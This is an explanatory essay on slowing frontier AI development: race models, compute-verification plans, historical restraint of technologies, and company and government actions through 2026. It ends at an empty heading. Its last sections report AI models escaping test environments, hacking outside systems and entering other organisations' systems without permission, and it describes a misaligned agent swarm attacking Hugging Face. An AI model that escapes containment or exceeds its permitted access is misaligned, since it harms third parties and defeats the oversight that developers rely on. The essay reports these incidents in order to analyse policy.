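Countries and companies can choose how many precautions to take, as well as whether to rush or wait. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team has a fixed level of skill and picks a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of skill minus safety builds the first powerful AI, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus that team's safety level.

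Skill varies at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, a team gains relatively little by skipping precautions. The teams also feel some enmity, e, towards one another. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and if e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins. When n teams know nothing about anyone's skill, including their own, the chance of disaster is:

1 − μ ÷ (e × n), or zero if this is negative

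The formulas for better-informed teams are longer. With μ at 1.5 and e at 1, they give these results:

| What each team knows | Disaster with two teams | Disaster with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 25% | 70% |
| Its own skill | 50% | 75% |
| Everyone's skill | 52% | 75% |

Halving the enmity would lower the first row to 0% and 40%. More teams usually raise the risk too, because each has a smaller chance of winning and so less to lose from cutting its own safety. But if teams know only their own skill and skill matters a great deal, adding teams can slightly lower the risk, because the winner is more likely to be a skilled team that didn't need to cut safety.

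More surprisingly, information makes the race more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model, because a leader who knows that a rival is close behind has to drop precautions to stay ahead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, find two opposing effects. Rivals who learn each other's capabilities may discover that they are far apart, which relieves the pressure, or close together, which adds to it. Armstrong and colleagues' result is a poor argument against inspections because their teams choose a safety level once and can't agree to slow down, so they have no use for information about whether a rival is keeping a promise.

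### Why companies race for a prize they may not want

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. In the model, when more firms share the same total resources, the industry spends more on speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives. Above a critical number of firms, each firm races even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for that firm.

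An example with invented numbers shows why racing to build AGI can be rational even for a firm that thinks it dangerous. Suppose AGI is worth 1 to the winner if it goes well, but has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe worth −3 to every firm. The expected value of winning is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. If another firm wins, the risk is the same but there is no prize, so the expected value is −1.2. Each firm would therefore rather win than let another firm win, though all of them would be better off if nobody raced. An executive who warns about AI while spending billions on it may therefore be sincere. Such a firm also has a selfish reason to want rules that bind everyone.

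The number of firms also affects whether limiting resources helps. More resources for each firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the danger reverses at the critical number. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains that with few firms, extra resources may improve safety, because each firm can spend more on it. A limit on compute could then delay AGI but make it more dangerous. Nobody knows whether today's small number of frontier companies is above or below the critical number. The researchers also see merit in a cautious public AI project, which could lead private firms to be more careful.

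Requiring firms to spend more on safety reduces risk less than one might expect if they remain free to race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) applies this to the White House accord, which provides for safety audits but doesn't limit how fast each company moves. In its model, when racing companies put 25% of their compute into safety, they put all the rest into capability research, and the risk of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 54%. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, it would fall to about 4%. The difference arises because a company that expects its models to be safer has less reason to hold back. This applies generally, though the exact figures depend on the scenario.

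### When rivals hold back without a treaty

Companies might sometimes limit their speed out of self-interest. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety advances at a steady rate, g, a fraction of the firms' top speed. Disaster can strike only while the leading firm's capabilities are ahead of safety, and it permanently ends both firms' profits. A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capabilities advance and shrink at rate β as its rival's advance.

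If the disaster risk is the same however far ahead of safety the leader is, the results depend on two cut-offs:

- Below (1 − g) × (α − β), only racing is an equilibrium.
- Between this and (1 − g) × α, the firms may either race or pace.
- Above (1 − g) × α, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not.

The lower cut-off is the extra profit growth the firms would get by racing together instead of pacing together. If the risk is smaller than that, a firm would prefer to race even if it could count on its rival to pace. With α at 2, β at 1 and g at 0.5, the cut-offs are 0.5 and 1. If safety advances at 90% of top speed instead of 50%, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research therefore makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms give up less growth by waiting for it.

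Even above the higher cut-off, the leader keeps racing if capabilities are already far ahead of safety, because it would have to wait too long for safety to catch up. Secrecy is another obstacle to pacing, which can last at moderate risk only if firms learn soon enough about the models their rivals have built but not yet released.

The firms in the model care only about profits, so executives who also value human survival would pace at lower levels of risk. On the other hand, safety in the model advances at the same rate whatever the firms do, while real companies can neglect it.

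*Racing to Ruin* examines a race between two firms in which stopping is permanent and each firm notices its rival's stop only after a delay. Each firm also fears that its rival may never stop. Both race until disaster strikes if they trust each other very little, but they will probably stop if they trust each other enough.

One of Fudenberg and Koh's examples suggests that moderately fast monitoring could work worse than slow monitoring. In it, each firm thinks its rival is only about 8% likely to be rational. If we measure time in years, the example assumes that further development would bring disaster within a year on average, which is why such low trust can be enough for the firms to stop. They can still stop together when news of a stop takes longer than about 2.3 years on average to arrive. With somewhat faster news, each prefers to let the other stop first and wait for confirmation,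 so neither stops. Early stopping becomes reliable again only when the average delay falls below about seven months. Agreeing in advance on a date to stop together wouldn't solve this, because each firm would still prefer to wait for proof that the other had stopped.

### Checking chips and data centres

An agreement between countries would need checks that both sides trust. Gan describes a plan by the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race and would pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040. Each country would declare its compute. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and companies could train models only in audited facilities.

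*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) explains how an agreement could use a compute threshold, the amount of compute above which a violation becomes possible. Inspectors would have to account for all compute above it, using methods such as chip tracking and on-site visits. The paper covers specialised AI chips but not ordinary processors or consumer graphics cards. It considers only whether the methods are technically feasible, not whether China or the United States would let foreign inspectors in.

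A threshold would also have to fall as training methods improve, because a party that cheats would need fewer chips. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can check what researchers have learned.

### Why time weakens an agreement

In Gan's model, a pause becomes more vulnerable to cheating over time, even while both countries comply. Their AI systems stay as they are, but their compute keeps growing. A country that starts to cheat later has more chips to cheat with, so it reaches the other's frontier sooner and leaves the other country less time to notice and respond.

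Gan's example starts with invented values for each country. Keeping the agreement is worth 2.5, cheating successfully 3.2, an open race 1 and waiting while the other cheats 0.6. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so the agreement needs inspections. If inspectors catch a cheat in time, the other country restarts and both end up in an open race. A 32% chance of getting caught is enough to remove the temptation:

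0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1 ≈ 2.5

As the time available shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to keep the chance at 32%. Better inspections cost more, and in the example neither country gains enough from the agreement to pay for inspections that find cheating in less than 18 months on average.

| Months into the pause | Months a cheating follower needs to catch up | Slowest average detection that still deters it |
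|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 31 months |
| 6 | 10.3 | 27 months |
| 12 | 8.6 | 22 months |
| 18 | 7.1 | 19 months |
| 24 | 5.7 | 15 months |

The agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. If inspections cost half as much, it lasts until month 31.8, and if they cost twice as much, it can't start. If compute doubles every three months instead of every six, it lasts only 10.9 months. Taking two months to restart development after an alarm has the same effect. If both sides commit to equal amounts of safety research, cooperation becomes more valuable and the agreement lasts until month 25.5. All of these are well short of the five years in the AI Futures Project's plan.

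The dates depend on invented values, so they are not forecasts for a real treaty. The conclusion that response time shrinks is much more reliable, because it assumes only that capabilities are frozen while compute grows. If the agreement also stopped compute growth, the catch-up time in the model would stay at twelve months. But governments would then have to limit chips that customers want for existing models, and also look for secret chip factories.

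Two further assumptions matter. The first is that overtaking the frozen frontier is enough to win. In Gan's calculations, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the paused leader, but the leader still finishes first after the planned restart. Cheating is therefore decisive only if the follower can use its temporary lead, for example in a war. The second assumption is that the follower has less compute than the leader. With equal compute, the follower catches up in 4.4 months from the start, and no agreement is possible at the assumed cost of inspections.

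Even with enough inspection to deter cheating, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. To catch 90% of cheats at the start of the pause, inspectors would have to find them within about five months on average. In the example, that would cost more than three times what either country gains from the agreement.

The safety benefit of a mutual pause is also uncertain. In the same scenario, a 24-month pause with safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 7% if the first country to finish can end the danger from both. If the other country continues its own dangerous development, the chance falls only to 79%. A treaty therefore needs terms for both the pause and what follows it.

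### The costs of collective restraint

Carlsmith supports building the capacity to restrain AI, but his main worry about international restraint is that it would concentrate power. Somebody would have to decide who may train which models, inspect everyone and punish violations. If safety research continued during a pause, somebody would also have to choose who may work with the most capable systems. National governments already regulate companies, but no equivalent body regulates them globally, and Carlsmith doubts that creating one would be desirable even if it made AI much safer.

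Suppose, in the worked example, that enforcing an agreement carries some chance of permanent tyranny, and that such tyranny is as bad as extinction. Mutual waiting, which is worth 0.675 without that danger, remains better than rushing alone until the chance of tyranny reaches 26%, and better than an even race until it reaches 48%. But a race can also end in tyranny, since its winner may gain the power to dominate everyone else, so the comparison has to include that danger on both sides.

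A company or country that slows down by itself concentrates power less, but it also does less to reduce the risk. Even if it drops out and shares its safety research, its competitors keep racing.

Democracies could lose ground to authoritarian states that cheat or use a pause to catch up. In the example, this lowers the value of a shared order. If that value falls from 0.75 to below 0.56, a country does better by rushing even when its rival waits. Supporters of an agreement therefore have to care about who is ahead when the agreement ends.

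Restraint can also provoke a backlash. If governments impose a badly designed rule that burdens people heavily without making anyone safer, voters may turn against AI regulation altogether, which would make a better rule harder to pass when the danger is clearer. Carlsmith accepts that such harms could make a particular form of restraint a mistake even while AI still poses a serious risk.

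## Historical cases of technologies held back

Many people think holding AI back is pointless because useful technology gets built regardless. If they are right, a company or country that stops only changes who builds superintelligence. Past attempts to restrain dangerous or profitable technologies offer a test of this view.

### The claim that technology is inevitable

The most careful version of the claim is the technological completion conjecture in *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009). It holds that unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Even a neglected line of research gets easier as instruments and knowledge improve, until a tiny effort is enough. Bostrom says the conjecture could be false if a capability is physically possible but too difficult to reach, or if people never develop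 a technology that they could have.

The conjecture doesn't specify when technologies will arrive or in what order, so it is compatible with a delay of a century. Bostrom adds that people need not use a capability once they have it. The conjecture is therefore an objection to a permanent ban, but not to pacing or a pause.

The history of invention suggests that if one person doesn't invent something, someone else often soon will. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones. Kelly (2010) reports in *Convergence* that at least six people claimed to have independently thought of electric railways, and suggests that if history ran again, similar inventions would appear in a similar order. Such cases show that one inventor's restraint achieves little, because if Bell had given up, Gray would have had a telephone ready. They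 are weaker evidence about what happens when everyone holds back, and they all involve technologies that people did build.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, apply the claim to AI. They work at Mechanize, the company that wants to automate labour, and argue roughly as follows:

1. Inventions follow quickly once their prerequisites exist. Enough compute to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.
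2. Societies can hold back a technology that has good substitutes. A country without nuclear power can burn coal or gas.
3. They can't hold back a technology that gives quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages. Many countries built nuclear weapons, and US limits on strong encryption collapsed within five years in the 1990s.
4. AI that replaces human workers would give such an advantage, so somebody will build it.

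Human cloning looks like a counterexample, but Barnett and colleagues reply that it would take decades to make a country more competitive and has been feasible for only about one generation.

The first premise has many exceptions. Grace (2022) points out in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. Bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year at the time. Drago adds in *Technocalvinism* that people in Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but never used wheels for transport.

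Drago also calls the argument unfalsifiable, because a believer can say that any technology people held back offered no decisive advantage, and that any they built late was only delayed. This is a fair criticism of the general claim, but Barnett and colleagues do name a test case, nuclear weapons, that can be checked against the historical record. In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, Kulveit objects that humanity could become better at coordinating. That is possible, though it may not happen in time to affect AI.

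Barnett and colleagues concede that delaying or regulating a technology may be possible, as they must, because they want to speed up automation. A temporary pause requires only that delay is possible. *Are technologies inevitable*, an essay from 2022, similarly argues that policy can greatly affect the timing, order and details of technologies, but that the major ones will probably appear eventually.

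### How researchers chose their counterexamples

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected dozens of cases for Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). Some were accidental, as when English inventors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. The United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union, however, deliberately abandoned radiological "death dust" weapons. Maas could include only cases with public records. He thinks people often gave up a technology because it looked unworkable or too expensive, and that treaties, public pressure or concern about risk were decisive in only a few cases.

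Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, listed technologies that she guessed were valuable and that people had slowed for safety or ethical reasons. One is a vaccine against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. US regulators banned human trials of such vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s.

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses a narrower definition. It looks for cases in which somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. The researchers found candidates by brainstorming, asking people and reading, then chose promising ones to study. They have investigated three:

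- **Geoengineering**, which would cool the planet, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. It could be worth $1–10 trillion a year and cost about a thousandth of that.
- **Nuclear power**, which many countries have banned or made much more expensive through regulation.
- **Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers**, which might have brought COVID-19 vaccines more than a month sooner.

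These sums are large, but society's gain is not the same as the decision-maker's. Pfizer, for example, would not have earned the full value of the lives an earlier vaccine would have saved. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* gives this as the biggest reason to doubt that the three cases show strong resistance to temptation.

All of these researchers looked for technologies that had been restrained, so their lists can't show how often attempts at restraint succeed. Twenty successes would be impressive out of thirty attempts, but not out of two hundred. Barnett and colleagues chose mostly failures, so their cases can't show the success rate either.

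### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. Some feared they might create a new disease or spread cancer genes. In July 1974, a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to stop the most worrying experiments, and researchers complied.

About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to replace the moratorium with safety rules. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria, and a few would remain off limits. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these rules into guidelines for the research it funded. It began to relax them about three years later, when the feared accidents had not happened.

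The complete halt therefore lasted about seven months, and the strict rules lasted a few years. The rules delayed some researchers. In 1978, a Harvard team had to take its work on the human insulin gene to a high-security laboratory in England. The company Genentech avoided the restrictions by building the gene chemically and produced human insulin that year.

The restraint held partly because the people who wanted to do the experiments wrote the rules and their main funder could enforce them. It was also limited, since most of the work could soon resume. The organisers left biological weapons off the agenda, although the Soviet Union was already planning to use the new methods to develop them.

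### Nuclear weapons

In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, almost every other country has promised not to acquire them and has agreed to inspections. In return, the countries that already had them promised to share peaceful nuclear technology and work towards disarmament.

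Maas counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that countries started or considered, most of which were abandoned. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. The test Barnett and colleagues propose therefore gives a mixed result. A few countries built nuclear weapons and refused to give them up, but most of those that considered building them went without a uniquely powerful technology for half a century.

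Many of the countries that held back from building nuclear weapons had protection from an ally. The United States, for example, pressed South Korea and Taiwan to end their weapons programmes while helping to defend them. Other countries found the bomb too expensive or decided that it would make them less safe. Restraint failed where governments felt threatened and could bear the penalties. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left it in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

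Giving up nuclear weapons may also leave a country more vulnerable to attack. Ukraine handed over the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s, and Russia later invaded. Historians disagree about whether Ukraine could have used the warheads, since Moscow controlled the launch codes.

### Heritable human genome editing

Since 2012, the gene-editing tool CRISPR has made it much easier to change genes. If scientists edit an embryo, the change can pass to the descendants of the person it becomes. At a summit in Washington in 2015, scientists from several countries declared that it would be irresponsible to create edited babies before the method was safe and society broadly agreed to it. Dozens of countries prohibit creating edited babies, and the US Congress has stopped regulators from considering applications to do so.

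In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. No other scientist is known to have created gene-edited children since, but this restraint is under new pressure. In 2025, a US start-up called Preventive announced that it had raised about $30 million to study embryo editing.

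Grace considers human genetic modification a striking case because countries have mostly refrained from it without a binding worldwide agreement, even though it might make them more competitive. But they have given up little so far. Most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can have a healthy child by screening their embryos instead. A government that wanted more intelligent citizens would also have to wait twenty years for them to grow up, a point Barnett and colleagues make about cloning.

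### The Soviet breach of the bioweapons ban

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. The United States had given up its own programme in 1969. This did little to weaken its military, because it could rely on nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention but broke it from the start. When the ban came into force in 1975, Soviet officials were expanding a secret weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, who prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. The government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. A senior scientist who defected in 1989 revealed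 the scale of the programme, and Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted the breach in 1992.

Soviet leaders could cheat on the Biological Weapons Convention for two decades because it provided for no routine inspections, and a weapons laboratory looks much like a vaccine laboratory. Many Soviet officials also believed that the United States was cheating. Western governments suspected the cause of the accident at Sverdlovsk but couldn't prove it, so the Soviet weapons programme continued.

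The United States and the United Kingdom kept to the ban, but complying gave countries no protection from the one that broke it.

### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life mostly uses only one. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of the opposite forms. In December 2024, a group of scientists warned in the journal *Science* that immune systems might fail to stop such a bacterium, and that the viruses that normally kill bacteria might not infect it. It could then spread through people, animals and crops.

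Some of those scientists had themselves worked towards mirror life and gave it up, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. Two charitable funders, the Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, have said they won't pay for attempts to create it, the environmental news site Ecoticias reports. In July 2026, the US government also refused federal money for mirror-life research. Researchers who break the rules can lose their grants and be shut out of new ones for five years. But no government had yet banned the research by law, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the US policy doesn't yet cover private research.

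No group is known to be trying to make a mirror organism, and experts think making one would take another 10 to 30 years. The biochemist Sebastian Oehm says in Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that mirror bacteria are "not very useful, but very dangerous". Scientists have given up little by holding back, because they can still work on mirror versions of single molecules, which may make good medicines.

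Deciding where to stop is the hard part. A mirror version of the ribosome, the structure that assembles proteins, would be useful for making drugs but would also bring a mirror cell closer. Oehm wants the line drawn far enough from the danger that crossing it slightly wouldn't cause a disaster. The chemist David Perrin doubts that the danger is that great, because some mirror molecules have provoked strong immune responses in animals and several antibiotics should still work.

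### How AI compares

The table compares the five technologies, at the time people tried to restrain them, with frontier AI. The ratings are rough judgments.

| Technology | Military value | Profit | Capable actors | Visibility | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Uncertain | Small at first, large later | Dozens of laboratories, soon hundreds | Low | Few |
| Nuclear weapons | Very high | Very small | A few dozen countries | Fairly high | Protection by an ally |
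| Heritable genome editing | Low | Modest | Many laboratories and clinics | Low | Embryo screening |
| Biological weapons | Disputed | None | Many countries | Very low | Nuclear weapons, for a few countries |
| Mirror life | Low, except for terrorists | Small | None yet | Low | Single mirror molecules |
| Frontier AI | Very high | Very high | A handful of companies, with others months behind | High for data centres, low for what they compute | Existing and specialised models, for some uses |

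None of the five combined great military value with large profits, as frontier AI does. Recombinant DNA came to support a huge industry, but Genentech was founded in 1976, after the scientists had agreed on their rules. AI companies already have investors, customers and thousands of staff who would lose from a halt. Maas adds that technologies were easier to abandon when they took a long time to develop and earned nothing along the way, whereas each new AI model can be sold.

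The small number of frontier companies makes AI easier to restrain. Inspectors can also find a large data centre more easily than a weapons laboratory disguised as a vaccine plant. But AI Impacts points out that a data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine. Mirror life would also be hard to notice, although *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reports that scientists may now have a way to detect it.

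The biggest difference between AI and genome editing is the availability of substitutes. Hospitals and offices can use existing models instead of newer ones, but a government that fears a rival's superintelligence can't defend itself with them. It might rely on an ally, as many countries did instead of building nuclear weapons. The United States and China, which lead the field, don't have that option.

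Grace questions whether dangerous AI is valuable at all. If a superintelligence would probably kill the people who built it, it is useless to them and they have no reason to build it. On this view, superintelligence is more like mirror bacteria than nuclear weapons. The comparison depends on what developers believe, because a company that expects to keep control of its AI will still want to build it.

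The cases also differ in what people were trying to prevent. Scientists had already joined DNA from different species before Asilomar, and the United States had used nuclear weapons in war long before the treaty, so restraint in those cases limited how people used a technology or how far it spread. With heritable genome editing and mirror life, people tried to stop something before anyone had done it, as a ban on superintelligence would. He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited babies within three years of the Washington summit, which shows that one person can do what everyone else has refrained from doing. The effort to prevent mirror life is too recent to show whether it can last.

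A few breaches of a restriction may be tolerable for one technology and disastrous for another. Nine nuclear powers are much less dangerous than thirty, so a nonproliferation treaty that mostly works is worth having. If a single uncontrolled superintelligence could cause a global catastrophe, a rule against building one would have to work almost perfectly.

### Why the record is hard to read

Failures of restraint are easier to see than successes. Most people know about nuclear weapons, but few have heard of the physicist Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Maas therefore thinks people underestimate how often restraint happens. He may be right, but some abandoned projects would have failed anyway, and counting them as restraint would exaggerate how often people gave up something useful.

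The causes are also disputed. A government that cancelled a nuclear programme may have feared war, run short of money or yielded to American pressure, and each explanation suggests a different lesson for AI. If cost was decisive, the case shows little about whether governments would give up a technology that pays for itself.

A restraint that has held for years may still be temporary. If there were a 5% chance each year that somebody would break it for good, it would still have about an even chance of lasting fourteen years (0.95¹⁴ ≈ 49%), which is roughly how long CRISPR has been available. The record on genome editing is therefore good evidence that people can delay a technology for a decade, which is all that supporters of a pause need it to show, but poor evidence that they can do without one permanently.

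Successfully holding back a technology doesn't show that doing so was wise. The ban on strep A vaccine trials lasted for decades and may have led to many deaths. AI Impacts thinks regulators are often too cautious because people blame them when something they approved goes wrong, but seldom when they block something useful.

Restraint can also last longer because it prevents the learning that might end it. Nuclear plants were getting cheaper with experience until around 1970, when regulation and public opposition began to limit construction. Builders then learned less, so the plants stayed expensive and few companies wanted them. Opponents of geoengineering experiments argue that nobody has shown the method to be safe, but showing that would require experiments. A pause in AI could likewise turn into a ban if developers had to prove that a stronger model was safe before they could build anything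 they needed to test its safety.

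## What companies and governments have done since 2023

Since 2023, AI companies have responded to calls to slow down by making promises, restricting releases and, more recently, bringing in outside evaluators. The US government has once forced a company to withdraw models from use. Through November 2026, these steps mostly changed who could use a model and when, and had little effect on how fast companies built the next one.

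### The 2023 letter

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signers wanted every major developer to join the pause and outsiders to be able to verify it. If companies didn't act quickly, they wanted governments to impose it. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk.

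No company announced a pause and no government imposed one. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said in April 2023 that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but was still building on GPT-4. Google said in May that it was already training its next model, Gemini, and Elon Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, in July.

None of the models released in those six months was clearly stronger than GPT-4, but that doesn't show that the companies complied. A frontier model takes many months to train and test, and gaps between releases occur even when everyone is working at full speed.

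The letter may have had more influence on governments. That November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, declared at Bletchley Park that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, but they didn't agree to limit its development.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind the models' capabilities, regardless of what its rivals did. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe. Under the new policy, Anthropic has to delay a dangerous model only while it is ahead of its rivals and does not yet have a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe.

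The change had no visible effect on the speed of development, because Anthropic had never announced a pause under the old policy. Game theory would also predict this change from a company in a stag hunt whose rivals keep racing. But the promise was valuable because it was supposed to hold under competitive pressure, and Anthropic gave it up when the pressure grew. That is a reason to trust other voluntary promises less, including those Anthropic has made since.

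### Finished models held back

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, saying the model was too good at hacking for general release. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

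The public therefore waited about two months, during which Anthropic kept developing new models. The delay gave defenders a head start, but the speed of software repairs limited how much it helped. In November, Infosecurity Magazine reported on a critical review of Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI. The reviewers counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers.

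The day after the Fable 5 launch, Amodei called for the government to have more power over such releases. He wanted mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic's proposal (2026) would also require developers to disclose risks and incidents and make them accountable to the government.

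Two days later, on 12 June, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) discusses the withdrawal alongside an executive order from the same month, which invited companies to show the government their models up to 30 days before release. OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Although the order disclaimed any licensing requirement, Lawfare argues that companies now need permission in practice.

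The withdrawal shows that a government can quickly take a frontier model out of use, at least when the developer is under its jurisdiction. It is much weaker evidence that a government can slow development, because an order to withdraw a model doesn't stop a company from training the next one. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release details about its testing framework, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether such decisions reduce risk.

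### What the employees asked for

In June 2026, Anthropic also asked the industry to build a way to slow or pause AI development together. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reports that companies would use it if AI began improving itself faster than society could manage.

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July similarly asked the US government to back international work on the technical and political tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. They argued that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet has the tools to coordinate a slowdown.

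Amodei signed, as did Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, added that pacing would work only internationally and that doing it badly could make things worse. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted laboratories to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

Someone could sign this because they want the ability to slow AI down, without wanting to slow it down now. The long list of senior signatories is good evidence that people inside the companies take the danger seriously, but it doesn't show that they would accept a slower pace at their own company.

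### Amodei's three steps

In mid-September, Amodei went further and wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He feared that within six to twelve months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He proposed three steps, which need not happen in strict order:

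1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

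Anthropic committed only to having the evaluators on site, who can establish whether a company is slowing down but don't slow it themselves. The limits on speed come under the second step, and Amodei said some forms of coordination would need government support because they are legally difficult. Competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.

Altman and Musk responded favourably to the call within days, according to Karpf, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed it. Their companies kept launching products. On 29 September, OpenAI presented products meant to make AI more persistent and independent, including a personal assistant. According to Basu, the New York Times reported during Altman's speech that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

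Altman also said that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". The delay might reduce pressure from shareholders, but it doesn't limit how fast OpenAI develops AI. The company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time.

### The response from the White House and China

The US and Chinese presidents discussed AI at their summit in Washington on 24 September. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which lists a US–China dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", with another exchange due by November. The two governments also agreed to set up a channel to communicate about incidents.

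China's foreign ministry (2026), in *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump*, reports that Xi supported continued dialogue and joint efforts to prevent misuse, and said that AI must stay under human control. Both governments therefore describe AI as having risks worth discussing, which is a necessary start for any agreement.

A channel for incidents could stop one country from mistaking an accident for an attack. But neither country would learn from it how much compute the other is using, and neither government promised to slow AI development. Xi also wanted the two countries to use each other's strengths and "not guard against each other". This is hard to reconcile with Amodei's plan, which combines cooperation on safety with continued limits on chip exports to China.

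Five days after the summit, Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that it calls for:

- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and prevent it from hacking other systems
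- an internal team that checks whether these controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The accord deals with a problem that had already occurred. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got out of test environments onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar failures.

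The accord creates no legal requirements but leaves room for future laws. Trump called it morally binding and said that companies should police themselves. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance also preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. Amodei called the accord "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the matter as settled. The accord covers part of Amodei's first step and does not limit the speed of AI development.

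### Evaluators inside the companies

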